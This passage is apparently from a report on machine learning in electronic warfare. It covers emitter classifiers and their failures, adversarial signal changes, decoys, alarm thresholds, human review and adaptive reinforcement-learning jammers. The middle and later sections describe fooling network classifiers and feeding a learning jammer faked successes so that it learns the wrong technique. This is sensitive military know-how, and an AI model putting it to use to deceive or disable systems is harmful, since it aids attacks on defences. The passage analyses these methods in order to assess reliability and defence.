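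Liu and colleagues point out that a network can correctly identify a signal recorded under unfamiliar conditions and misidentify one recorded under familiar conditions, so finding that a signal is unusual is different from finding that its label is wrong. Adapting a classifier to a new receiver can also make it worse at noticing unknown transmitters. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) explains that most adaptation methods assume the old and new recordings contain the same devices. If the new recordings include an unknown device, forcing the two sets to match may make its signals resemble those of a known device. A team that adapts a classifier therefore needs to retest its detection of unknown signals, even if accuracy on known signals has improved.

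### Deliberate deception

An opponent can also cause errors on purpose, most simply by transmitting a real radar's waveform from something that isn't the radar. A classifier that labels the waveform correctly will then mislead its user about what is transmitting it. *BladeSEI* raises the possibility that one software-defined transmitter could imitate several radars operating at once. A commander might then mistake one vehicle with an antenna for an air defence battery.

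Recognising individual transmitters could expose some decoys, since a copied waveform still passes through the decoy's own hardware. This requires earlier recordings of the real radar and a strong signal. At 10 dB, the best network in the chamber was already making many mistakes in telling apart the 12 radios it was trained on.

Imitation also works against radars. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (Wang, Han et al., 2025) describes jammers that record a radar's pulse and send back delayed copies. The radar measures distance from an echo's delay, so each copy can appear as a target at the wrong distance. Several copies create a cluster that hides the real aircraft. Checking that the waveform is genuine doesn't help much, because the copies preserve the structure of the radar's own pulse.

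An opponent can deceive the neural network more subtly by making small changes to a signal that matter little to ordinary radar processing but push the network towards a wrong label. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, tested this on nine networks that a radar might use to recognise ten types of jamming. Each network was more than 98% accurate on unaltered signals. With their method, changes prepared on one network and used against another caused a wrong label 67% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the best older method.

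The researchers, from China's National University of Defense Technology, ran the experiment entirely in simulation. They included timing errors, phase shifts and noise but didn't transmit the altered signals over the air. They assumed that the attacker couldn't see inside the target network but knew the format of its input. The attacker's network and the target also came from the same group of nine, all built to recognise the same ten types of simulated jamming. A real opponent would know less about what the target had learned.

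Any wrong label counted as a success, so the 67% doesn't mean an attacker could choose which mistake the radar made. The figure is probably too high for a first encounter with an unfamiliar radar. Still, it is a good reason not to treat accuracy on ordinary signals as evidence that a system can resist deception. The simulated changes also did not weaken the jammer's false echoes, and they raised the background noise too little to set off the radar's usual alarm.

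The target here was a radar's jamming classifier, not the receiver an aircraft uses to detect radars. Receivers that use similar networks on the raw signal may well have the same weakness, but that needs to be tested separately.

### What the defences can do

Developers can respond to the failures above by training a network on more varied data, with different days, distances, temperatures and receivers, and with missing and mixed pulses. This helps most with variation that they can foresee. The ORACLE networks were trained on signals from four distances and still failed at others in between, so adding conditions does not guarantee that a network will work in new ones. The final test should use conditions that the developers kept out of training. The training data should also include deliberately altered signals, but an opponent can look for changes that the developers left out.

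A physical model can rule out answers that make no physical sense. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* tests two such rules. One favours groups of pulses with regular intervals, and the other penalises groups whose direction changes faster than a real emitter's could. The researchers used the rules to choose which version of the trained network to keep.

The interval rule raised the F1 score from 0.767 to 0.779 when 20% of pulses were missing, but lowered it from 0.753 to 0.740 when 30% were missing. These differences are much smaller than the variation between individual streams, so they are weak evidence. The reversal is plausible because even correctly sorted pulses look irregular when many are missing. Some radars also vary their intervals on purpose. Rules about movement should be harder to evade, since an opponent can reprogram a ship's radar in software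 but can't move the ship 10 km in a second. Two decoys transmitting in turn could still imitate such a jump.

Courtat and colleagues suggest running a conventional chain in parallel with the AI, which provides a second identification for comparison. This should be most useful against changes tailored to neural networks, because a program that compares a few measured values with a table doesn't necessarily share the network's weakness. Xing and colleagues didn't test this combination. A parallel chain is much less useful against a decoy that transmits a faithful copy of a known waveform, since both chains will find the same match. The two chains will also tend to produce different results for new signals, which are the main reason for having the AI. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which result takes priority, or what the system should do while the results conflict.

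Comparing signatures against a library, as Com* does, may avoid some of the weaknesses of an ordinary classifier, but an opponent who can reproduce a stored signature can still get the corresponding label. Courtat and colleagues' description of the comparison as "inherently protected against external attacks" is therefore too strong.

### Signs of an unreliable identification

An operator can't inspect a network's reasoning during a mission but can see some warning signs, and software can look for others. Liu and colleagues built a program that runs four checks on each answer. It alters the signal slightly 20 times to see whether the label changes, and it compares the signal with stored examples of the transmitter the network named. It also checks whether the recording conditions resemble those in training, and whether basic properties such as power and variation look normal.

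On the WiSig recordings, the program kept 28% of the confident answers, and the error rate fell from 45% to 22%. On Bluetooth it kept 20%, and the error rate fell from 14% to 4%. On ORACLE it kept about half, and 83% of those were still wrong. A label can be stable and still wrong if the new conditions have moved the signal well into the range the program associates with another transmitter. The checks also raised the processing time from about 2 to 29 milliseconds per sample. That delay is negligible for an operator studying an unfamiliar emitter but far too long for handling every pulse.

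The table combines these checks with signs that follow from the failures described earlier.

| Sign | What may have happened | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The label rests on a few pulses or one short interception | Several library entries fit the same fragment | Wait for another interception, if there is time |
| The label changes as more pulses arrive | The signal is weak, or two emitters are mixed | Look at the sorted pulses before the label |
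| Two "different" emitters share a direction and frequency and never overlap in time | The software has split one radar into two | Treat them as one until there is evidence of a second |
| Confidence is high but the signal is far from every stored example | The type is missing from the list | Label it unknown and save the recording |
| The conventional chain gives another answer | The radar is using a new mode, or the network is wrong | Check which measurements the two chains disagree about |
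| The crew has a new receiver or antenna, or is in an unfamiliar area | Conditions no longer match the training data | Compare the system's answers on friendly emitters of known identity |
| The position or movement doesn't fit the supposed radar | The emitter is a decoy, or the location is wrong | Look for the radar with a camera or another sensor |

Friendly emitters are especially useful for checking the system because the operator already knows what they are. If the system misidentifies several friendly radars that it normally recognises, something has probably changed in the receiver or the surroundings. Correct identification of friendly radars is weaker evidence that the system will identify enemy radars correctly, because the training data for enemy radars are usually poorer.

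When the signs suggest that a label is unreliable, the operator can use a less specific one. "Surveillance radar, model uncertain" may still be correct when the named model is wrong, and it may be enough for a pilot deciding whether to turn away, but not for an analyst who wants to claim that a particular battery has moved. The display should let the operator enter the less specific label and pass it on with the number of pulses and receivers behind it, because a staff officer who sees only a name on a map cannot see any of these signs.

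## When it pays to act before checking

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on if a needless response does little harm and ignoring a real threat could mean losing a ship. The calculation starts with the share of alarms that are real, which is usually much lower than the detector's accuracy suggests. Numbers in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.

### What an alarm means when threats are rare

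Suppose one signal in 1,000 comes from a threat, and a detector catches 98% of threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless signals. Out of 100,000 signals, 100 come from threats, and the detector catches 98 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 999 of the 99,900 harmless signals. So 98 of the 1,097 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

Catching every threat would barely change this figure, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that looks for intruders in computer networks, and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. A buyer who knows only the detection rate can't work out how likely an alarm is to be real.

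A second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, would confirm 96 of the 98 real threats the first sensor caught and only about 10 of its 999 false alarms. Alarms raised by both sensors would be right about 91% of the time, but the other two real threats would go unconfirmed.

### How much a second opinion adds

The jump from 9% to 91% depends entirely on the sensors making independent mistakes. If the second sensor works from the same badly sorted pulses, it may repeat all 999 false alarms, and the crew's alarms would still be right only 9% of the time. Even if it repeats only one false alarm in ten, instead of one in a hundred, the two sensors are right just 49% of the time when they agree.

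Developers often have several language models vote on an answer, but there is good evidence that models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging numerical estimates from 15 models did not reduce their shared error, whereas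 independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four.

These models answered written questions, so the percentages don't apply to radar. The cause probably still applies, since classifiers trained on the same recordings will tend to make errors on the same signals. Before counting a second system as a check, a commander should ask whether it shares an antenna, a sorting program, a threat library or training data with the first. A camera, for example, shares almost none of these with a radar receiver.

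### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *C* the harm of acting when it isn't, and *B* the loss that acting in time avoids when it is. If there is no time for a check, acting is better than doing nothing when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

The classifier's confidence score can't stand in for *p* unless developers have calibrated it for the mission's conditions, including how rare threats are.

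The table applies the formula to two actions, using 100 alarms of which nine are real. The units of harm are arbitrary. Firing has the larger *C* because the target might be an airliner.

| | Releasing a decoy | Firing a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the alarm is false (*C*) | 1 | 400 |
| Loss avoided if the threat is real (*B*) | 100 | 100 |
| Threshold | 1% | 80% |
| Net benefit of acting on all 100 alarms at once | 809 | −35,500 |
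| Net benefit of waiting for an independent second sensor that always answers in time | 881 | 518 |

The same 9% justifies releasing the decoy and comes nowhere near justifying the missile. After the second sensor agrees, 91% is enough for both.

The last row assumes the check always finishes in time. Waiting for the second sensor improves the decoy's result by only 72, so the advantage disappears if the check comes too late in more than about 8% of real attacks. For the missile, waiting is always better than firing at once. But if the check comes too late in more than about 59% of real attacks, the harm from the few mistaken shots outweighs the benefit, and the crew would do better not to fire at all.

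Doctors face the same choice between doing nothing, testing, and treating without a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat at once above the upper one. A test is worth its risks only between the two, and a faster or more reliable test widens that range. The same approach is useful for AI outputs, which can be too weak to justify a check or strong enough to act on without one.

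### Flares for one real attack in a thousand alarms

*Optimisation of Flare and Chaff Programs* (Hovland, 2006), written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, considers an aircraft carrying 30 flares, which burn to draw heat-seeking missiles away. The aircraft's missile warner detects 97% of attacks and gives a false alarm every two hours on average. Real attacks come once in 2,000 hours, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

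Releasing flares is still worthwhile in Hovland's example. An aircraft without flares survives one attack in ten, so its chance of loss on a five-hour mission is about 0.22%. If it releases five flares at every alarm and they work 90% of the time, the chance of loss falls to 0.03%.

Flares wasted on false alarms leave fewer for a real attack. Hovland compared the five-flare salvo with a hypothetical salvo that uses all 30 flares and always works. The 30-flare salvo raised the chance of loss to 0.145%, nearly five times the figure for the five-flare salvo, because the first alarm is almost certainly false and responding to it empties the dispensers. *C* therefore has to include the aircraft's loss of later protection, and it grows as the stock runs down. Hovland insists that the numbers only illustrate the model and should not guide operations.

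The US Army had a similar problem in combat. According to *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures/Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)*, DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2005, the Army fitted about 68 aircraft with a new missile warner that releases flares automatically, then stopped using it because of its high false alarm rate. False alarms waste flares, and they may also lead crews to dismiss real warnings. The Army allowed the system to be used again after more training, while the contractor worked on new software. That software focused on a shorter list of threats chosen for the current operations, so some of the improvement may have come from reducing protection against other missiles. In the following year's report, DOT&E judged the system effective and suitable for combat in Iraq and Afghanistan.

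Crews can set a switch to choose whether decoys are released without a human check, but the switch's labels may mislead. According to the manufacturer's brochure for the *ALE 47*, a dispenser for flares and other decoys, release requires the aircrew's consent in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode. But on the Chinook helicopter, according to the US Army manual *TM 1-1520-240-10*, both modes release decoys "without operator action" when the missile detector reports a threat. A commander who counts on "semi-automatic" as a human check should find out how it works on that aircraft.

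### Choosing what to check when reviewers are busy

A reviewer with a long queue can't check everything and should start with the output where a check would prevent the most harm on average, which isn't always the one with the lowest confidence. Suppose one identification has a 40% chance of being wrong and an error would cause 1 unit of harm, while a second has a 5% chance and an error would cause 50. A perfect check prevents an average of 0.4 units of harm for the first and 2.5 for the second, so the reviewer should start with the second, even though it is more likely to be correct.

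*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves a general version of this rule. When the number of reviews is fixed, total loss is lowest if reviewers take the cases where a review is expected to prevent the most loss, after subtracting the losses from the review itself and from the reviewer's own mistakes. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the harm of keeping other work waiting. In its model, a check is worthwhile only above a certain level of risk, and that level rises as delay becomes more harmful. A standing order to check every output for one minute therefore uses time on safe outputs that would be better spent on dangerous ones.

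### How many looks are enough

Evidence often arrives in pieces. A receiver picks up another signal from a rotating radar each time the beam sweeps past, and the crew has to decide when to stop waiting for more. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for deciding when to stop during the Second World War, when the US Navy wanted to compare shell designs without firing more rounds than necessary. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945, reprinted 1992) describes how to test the evidence after every observation instead of fixing the number of observations in advance.

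Suppose the emitter is either a missile-guidance radar or a weather radar. Each look's score is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the guidance radar is to produce it than the weather radar. A look that is twice as likely from the guidance radar scores about 0.7, and one that is twice as likely from the weather radar scores about −0.7. The receiver adds up the scores and stops when the total passes an upper or lower limit. For a 1% error rate in each direction, the limits are ±ln(0.99/0.01), or about ±4.6. For 10%, they are about ±2.2.

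If each look moves the total towards the correct limit by 0.5 on average, the expected number of looks is the average final total divided by 0.5. With 1% error rates, the test ends at the correct limit 99% of the time and at the wrong one 1% of the time, so the average final total is 0.98 × 4.6, or 4.5, which takes about 9 looks. With 10% error rates, it is 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76, which takes about 3.5 looks. If the beam comes round every four seconds, the stricter test takes 36 seconds on average and the looser one takes 14.

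Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer looks on average. The 9 and 3.5 are slight underestimates, because the total usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. Adding the scores is valid only if the looks are independent. If a hillside reflects the signal the same way every time, nine looks may provide little more evidence than one.

The cost thresholds can be placed on the same logarithmic scale as the total. A probability of 9% is odds of about 1 to 10, or −2.3 on that scale, so the total can start there. This is already above the decoy's threshold of −4.6. The missile's 80% threshold is at 1.4, another 3.7 units away, which takes about seven looks to reach if the threat is real.

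An average detection time is less helpful when there is a deadline, because some tests run much longer than others. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) presents tests designed to maximise the chance of detecting an effect by a fixed time. For measurements with normally distributed noise, the best such test never announces a detection before the deadline. A navy that asks for the best chance of an answer within 20 seconds may therefore get a different system from one that asks for the fastest answer on average.

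People don't handle deadlines perfectly either. In *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), participants had to judge the movement of a canoe. The best strategy was to require the same amount of evidence for most of the available time, then quickly lower that requirement near the end. Most participants lowered it differently.

In EW, the deadline is often unknown because the emitter can switch off or move at any moment. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) studies testing when the opportunity may vanish at random. If each look carries a 5% chance of losing the opportunity, the opportunity survives nine looks 63% of the time and three or four looks about 84% of the time.

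### Letting the classifier decline

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of letting a classifier return "unknown" to C. K. Chow in 1957. In the simplest version of Chow's rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out, every error carries a penalty of 1 and returning "unknown" carries a penalty of *c*. The classifier returns "unknown" when the probability of a threat lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, it labels a signal a threat when that probability is above 80%, harmless when it is below 20%, and unknown in between.

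This version would label the 9% alarm harmless because it treats a missed threat and a false alarm as equally bad, which is wrong for most military uses. If the penalty is 10 for a missed threat, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for declining to label, the same reasoning has the classifier decline whenever the chance of a threat is between 2% and 80%. It would then pass the 9% alarm to a person or another sensor.

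The penalty for declining, *c*, is low only if something useful happens next. When a missile is seconds away and nobody can study the signal, *c* rises. At 0.5 in the simple version, there is no longer a range in which declining is better than guessing. Designers therefore need to assign an action to "unknown", such as turning away or releasing a decoy, before the system enters service.

Chow's rule also requires accurate probabilities. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguous signals, which fit several known types, from novel ones, which differ from everything in the training data. A low confidence score can reveal an ambiguous signal, but novel signals often don't receive low scores. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before the classifier sees it. The filter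 suits novel signals and works with any classifier, but it can't learn from the classifier's mistakes, so a system may need to reject signals based on confidence as well.

### Where the numbers are weakest

Hovland calls the missile attack rate "very small, very uncertain and difficult to assess", and even a long campaign produces few attacks to count. But the crew may not need an exact base rate. If one signal in 10,000 is a threat, the original detector's alarms are right about 1% of the time, which is roughly the threshold for releasing the decoy. If one in 100 is a threat, they are right about half the time, which is still well below the threshold for firing the missile. Across that range, the crew should never fire on a single alarm, and it should release the decoy except at the lowest base rates.

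*B* can be just as uncertain, because measuring it requires knowing what would have happened without the countermeasure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'* quotes DOT&E's finding that the data were "not adequate" to assess how well the aircraft's new system jams. The test ranges did not represent the threats well enough, and testers had not collected data without the system for comparison.

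An opponent can also deliberately change the odds. Hovland's model assumes that false alarms come from random noise and that attacks are independent. With five-flare salvos and one false alarm every two hours, the dispensers last 12 hours on average. An opponent who can imitate a missile's signature could empty them in minutes and then attack. Probabilities based on past alarms would then be useless, as would a fixed rule that the opponent can observe.

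Harm to third parties is hard to measure on the same scale as the loss of a ship, and the 400 in the table does not measure the value of an airliner full of people. It can be more honest to work backwards from the probability. Firing at 9% makes sense only if the loss avoided is at least ten times as bad as shooting down an innocent aircraft, and a commander can judge whether that is true without assigning a number to either. Some harms should be treated as fixed limits rather than weighed against other losses, and the law may forbid the shot whatever the formula gives.

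Waiting also changes the probability that an aircraft is hostile. That probability rises if the aircraft keeps closing for 20 seconds without answering the radio, even if the receiver has picked up nothing new about its radar, and falls if the aircraft turns away. The crew gets this evidence only by waiting, so a check that seems too slow may be more useful than its accuracy alone suggests.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

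Acting before checking is easier to justify when a mistake can be stopped quickly. Suppose a jammer does 1 unit of harm for every second it blocks a friendly radio. If it runs unchecked for an hour, a mistake does 3,600 units of harm. If an operator checks the target after jamming starts and can stop it within 30 seconds, the same mistake does at most 30. It is therefore acceptable to start jamming with a much lower probability that the target is correct.

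Acting first only works if someone is checking and the stop command gets through. Some actions that do little damage still have permanent effects. Switching on a jammer for one second can reveal the aircraft's position and let the opponent record the jamming technique, and switching it off doesn't undo either. Launching a decoy is partly reversible, because the crew can't recover it but can usually load another one later.

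If the crew can stop an action, a best estimate of the threat's probability is enough to start it, because later evidence can correct the estimate. For an irreversible action, even the lowest plausible estimate should meet the threshold. When one signal in 1,000 is a threat, agreement between two independent sensors raises the probability of a threat to 91%, above the 80% required to fire the missile. If the true rate might be one in 10,000, the same agreement raises it to only 49%, and the crew should hold fire until a third independent sensor agrees, which would raise it to about 99%.

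## Jamming that adapts without asking an operator

An operator can switch off a jammer that is blocking the wrong radio, but only after noticing the mistake. By then, a jammer that selects its own techniques may have tried several more, and the results may have changed what it will do next. Anyone checking such a system therefore needs to know how it measures success, as well as what it may transmit.

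### Sense, transmit, judge, adjust

Suppose a radar is tracking an aircraft that carries an adaptive jammer. The jammer measures the radar's pulses, chooses a technique such as sending back false echoes, and transmits. Then it listens for a change in the radar's pulses. If the radar returns to searching the sky, the jammer raises its estimate of how well false echoes work against that radar. If the radar keeps tracking, the jammer lowers the estimate and tries another technique, perhaps noise.

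No jammer can try every technique against every radar, so a model has to predict how the untested combinations will perform. Haigh's lecture illustrates this with nine countermeasures and six environments, or 54 combinations. The system has measured a few of them and estimates the rest. If the model predicts a good result, the system may choose a technique that nobody has ever used against the radar it faces.

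### Learning from rewards

Much of the research on this loop uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the highest reward. The program observes a state, such as the radar's current mode, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, which is a number for how well the action worked.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Jamming Strategy Optimization through Dual Q-Learning Model against Adaptive Radar*, simulated a jammer protecting an aircraft from a radar with four modes: search, acquisition, tracking and guidance. The jammer first chooses between narrow and wide noise, then sets the frequency and timing of each jamming pulse. For every pair of state and action it stores an estimated value, *Q*, and updates it after each round:

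new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best *Q* in the next state − old *Q*)

The learning rate, *α*, sets how far one result moves the estimate, and *γ* sets how much later rewards count. The simulation used *α* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.8. If the old value is 2, the reward is 10 and the best value in the next state is 5, the new value is 2.12. A low learning rate stops one lucky result from dominating the estimate, but the jammer needs many rounds to learn.

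The jammer also sometimes has to try actions that don't look best, or it would never discover better ones. In this simulation, it chose between narrow and wide noise at random about 45% of the time in round 10 and 2% of the time in round 50. A random choice could endanger the crew if a missile is approaching.

Splitting the decision into two steps cut the learning time by 35% compared with the standard version of the method, and the radar spent 65% fewer rounds in guidance mode. Both versions settled within 200 rounds. Each round lasted as long as the radar's beam stayed on the aircraft, 80 to 140 milliseconds, so 200 rounds take at least 16 seconds, during which a missile could cover much of its flight. The simulated radar also changed modes according to fixed rules, which made it easier to learn than an opponent who adapts.

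Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulation to Semi-Physical Validation*, trained both the radar and the jammer using a method modeled on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. The radar can send an ordinary chirp, or a decoy pulse followed by the real one on another frequency. The jammer can send noise or delayed copies of the signals it receives. Xie and colleagues trained one side until it won 55% of 100 consecutive rounds, froze it, and trained the other side to catch up. They repeated this until each side had seven versions of increasing skill.

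The radar learned to detect its target with a probability of about 0.86 against the weakest jammer and 0.56 against the strongest. Xie and colleagues then ran trained versions on real signal generators and receivers, where each decision took 29 milliseconds. The best radar kept its detection probability above 0.63 in every scenario, though it faced the fifth of the seven jammers rather than the strongest.

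This is better evidence than most of the field offers, since Xie and colleagues report that most learning-based methods for resisting radar jamming have been tested only in numerical simulations. The hardware trial still tested what the programs had learned beforehand. One of the simulations introduced a stronger jammer only after every 20,000 training episodes, which is more encounters than any aircraft will have with the same radar.

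In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned with how little experience a radar has to learn from. They consider earlier learning methods impractical for real-time use because those methods need too many samples. Their simulated radar divides each pulse into short parts and can change frequency between them. In one example, the radar uses 6, 14, 14 and 22 MHz while the jammer uses 6, 6, 14 and 14 MHz, so only the second and fourth parts get through. With eight frequencies, the radar would have 4,096 possible patterns, and each pulse would show the result of only one.

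Their method uses knowledge of what the jammer can do to estimate how the other patterns would have performed. They prove that the radar's total shortfall, compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, grows roughly with the square root of the number of pulses. Quadrupling the number of pulses therefore roughly halves the average shortfall per pulse. In simulation, the method learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. It is a promising way to deal with the shortage of data, but it needs a correct list of the jammer's options, which is hardest to get for a new jammer.

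The designer's choice of reward matters as much as the learning method. In *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026), the reward for a simulated radio jammer balances disruption against the risk of detection, because a radio that detects jamming moves to another channel and the jammer has to find it again. If a strong signal blocks 90% of the traffic for two seconds and the jammer then spends three seconds searching, it blocks 36% on average. A weaker signal that blocks 50% and goes unnoticed does more damage, but a jammer rewarded only for immediate disruption would tend to choose the strong signal.

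### Judging the effect from outside

In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the jammer's reward was the negative of the radar's own detection probability, which no real jammer could see because the figure exists only inside the radar. Jamming acts only on receivers, according to GlobalSpec's *Introduction to Electronic Warfare Modeling and Simulation*, and a radio receiver may give no outward sign of whether it is still picking up signals. A radar usually transmits from the same place it receives, so its next pulses offer a clue to whether the jamming worked.

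Liu, Zhang and colleagues used that clue in a jammer that compares seven measurements of the radar's signal before and after jamming, including power, bandwidth and pulse interval, and converts the difference into a reward. A wider bandwidth counts as success because a radar may widen its signal to overcome jamming. But the simulated radar also widened its signal, from 150 to 800 MHz, when it moved from acquiring the aircraft to tracking it, the change the jammer is meant to prevent.

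In that case, two of the seven measurements would count as success, two would count as failure, and three would stay the same. The reward would depend on the weights, which the method recalculates from how much each measurement has varied recently. The jammer still learned to keep the radar in its least threatening mode, so the weights worked well enough against this radar. Against an unfamiliar one, nobody would know in advance whether a wider signal was bad for the radar or for the aircraft. Liu, Zhang and colleagues warn that performance gets worse when the jammer misreads the radar's mode or pulses.

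Even the person at the receiver can fail to recognize jamming. RF Globalnet (2023) describes a subtle kind in which the radio seems normal but no friendly signal comes through, and operators often assume that the radio is faulty. An opponent listening from outside has less evidence of whether the jamming worked. If a radio network falls silent, the jamming may have succeeded, or the users may have finished talking or switched to a cable.

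Jamming crews can sometimes see the effect directly. The Ukrainian manufacturer Phantom Defense says its systems detected more than 11,500 Russian drones in a year and neutralised about 7,500, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in October 2026. The company intercepts the drones' video, so it can watch what happens to them. These are the company's own figures, but video of a drone losing control is much better evidence that jamming worked than a change in the drone's radio signal, and few radars give a jamming crew anything similar.

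### Teaching a jammer the wrong lesson

An opponent who knows that a jammer learns from reactions can fake those reactions. Suppose noise works against a radar 60% of the time, and the jammer has learned to value it at 0.6. False echoes never work, so their value is 0. Whenever the jammer sends false echoes, the radar crew switches to search mode while a second radar quietly keeps tracking the aircraft. The jammer scores each switch as 1.

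With a learning rate of 0.2, and ignoring later rewards, five faked successes raise the value of false echoes to 0.67. The jammer now selects false echoes over other techniques, even though they don't work. The crew can wait to exploit this until it fires a missile.

*How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) considers a more refined version, in which an aircraft probes a radar and infers from its responses what the radar is optimising. The calculation relies on Afriat's theorem, a result from economics for inferring preferences from choices. If the radar deliberately responds a little less well than it could, the calculation gives the wrong answer. In a follow-up, *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), the radar chooses its responses so that its true strategy remains a possible explanation for them but looks like a poor one.

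Radio users can use similar tricks. Pourranjbar, Kaddoum and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks*, simulated users who lure a jammer onto a sacrificial channel while they keep communicating on others. In *DeepFake* (2020), a transmitter sends fake signals to provoke a jammer. The transmitter can then draw energy from the jamming or reflect the jamming signal to carry its own data.

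This research is theoretical or simulated, and it doesn't show that anyone has fooled a learning jammer in combat. Still, a crew that suspects what the jammer is doing could use the trick with the second radar without an algorithm. Faking a lost target also sacrifices some of the radar's real tracking.

A lower learning rate would make the jammer harder to fool. At 0.02, the crew in the example would have to fake 46 successes instead of five. But the jammer would also need 46 genuine successes to learn the same thing about a technique that works every time. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a missile turning away, is a better safeguard, but it comes late and is scarce.

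### From lookup tables to learning in flight

Haigh advises developers to move towards full cognition in small steps, and to ask whether a system needs to understand its surroundings better, make better decisions, or learn from its mistakes. The steps below apply that advice to a jammer.

| Step | What happens when a known radar changes its signal | What testers can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | The jammer uses a stored default or does nothing | Every entry |
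| Mission-aware choice | It picks a stored technique that suits the task and the other threats | The techniques and the rules for choosing |
| Adaptive jamming | It adjusts frequency, timing or power as it listens | The range of settings and the method of adjustment |
| Full in-mission learning | It changes its own way of choosing, and may devise a new technique | The learning process, the starting version and the outer limits |

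The US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, examined these possibilities in a 2016 study, *Responding to Uncertain or Adaptive Threats in Electronic Warfare*. Its chair, Werner Dahm, said at a briefing reported in C4ISRNET's *what is the difference between adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare* (2016) that forces can no longer count on knowing the right response before they arrive, and have to work it out on the spot, because opponents can now change signals in software. Slow reprogramming was acceptable in the Cold War, he said, because there were very few enemy systems.

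Dahm was more doubtful about how soon a machine could do this. He called cognitive EW the "Holy Grail", meaning a system that enters an area knowing nothing about the enemy's equipment, provokes it, studies the reaction, and quickly finds a countermeasure. Developers had yet to identify ways to build one. He said simpler adaptive systems offered surprisingly large benefits and could be achieved on the Air Force's timescales. That still looks like good advice, partly because testers can examine a simpler system more thoroughly.

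Others were more optimistic. Defence Industries' *Pentagon Looks To Adaptive EW Systems To Thwart Future Adversaries* (2016) reported that scientists developing the technology said it could be on the battlefield within ten years. Seven years later, Colonel Joshua Koslov, who commanded the US Air Force wing that reprograms EW systems, called cognitive EW more of a "buzzword" than a near-term reality. According to Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023), he told reporters that equipment that makes decisions and reprograms itself in the field was "pretty far away", and that until it arrived there would have to be a "man in the loop". He was referring to the specialists who write new mission data files, not to an operator who approves each change of jamming frequency.

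Reports from 2026 describe equipment at several of these steps. According to Mint, Russian missiles and drones carry antennas that detect the direction of jamming and counter it within a fraction of a second, and Ukraine has fielded a jammer whose algorithms look for ways around those antennas. The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios* reports that India's defence research organisation is still looking for industrial partners to help develop a jammer against AI-enabled radios. The jammer has to work against radios that change frequency 2,000 times a second, at ranges of up to 20 km. The radios stay on each frequency for 500 microseconds, and at full range the signals' travel time can take up about 130 of those microseconds.

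*Categorization of Jammers for Spaceborne SAR Systems*, which covers satellites that map the ground by radar, calls an intelligent jammer "a theoretical construct at the moment", because the jammer would have to calculate convincing false targets as the satellite passes.

None of these reports describes a jammer in service that rewrites its own decision rules during a mission. Armed forces have good reason to keep such a jammer secret, so Koslov's view may be out of date without the public knowing.

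### Lima and the side effects of jamming

Ukraine's Lima system shows both what jamming can achieve and how hard its effects are to confirm. A unit called Night Watch uses Lima to send false satellite navigation signals (spoofing) to missiles, drones and guided bombs. According to Mint, the unit says Lima brought down two Russian ballistic missiles that fell into the Dnipro River in 2026. Its officers also say that a false signal made a hypersonic Kinzhal missile turn in November 2025, and that the missile broke up under the strain. A major in the unit puts Lima's range at about 190 km.

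Several Ukrainian and Western air-defence experts told the Wall Street Journal that a system like Lima can defeat ballistic missiles. Their view makes the claims plausible but doesn't confirm any particular one. Ukraine won't say how often jamming, rather than a fault in flight, brings down a missile or drone, and the two can be hard to tell apart. This would be a serious problem for a jammer that learned from such cases, because it could count a missile that failed by itself as a success for whichever technique it was using at the time.

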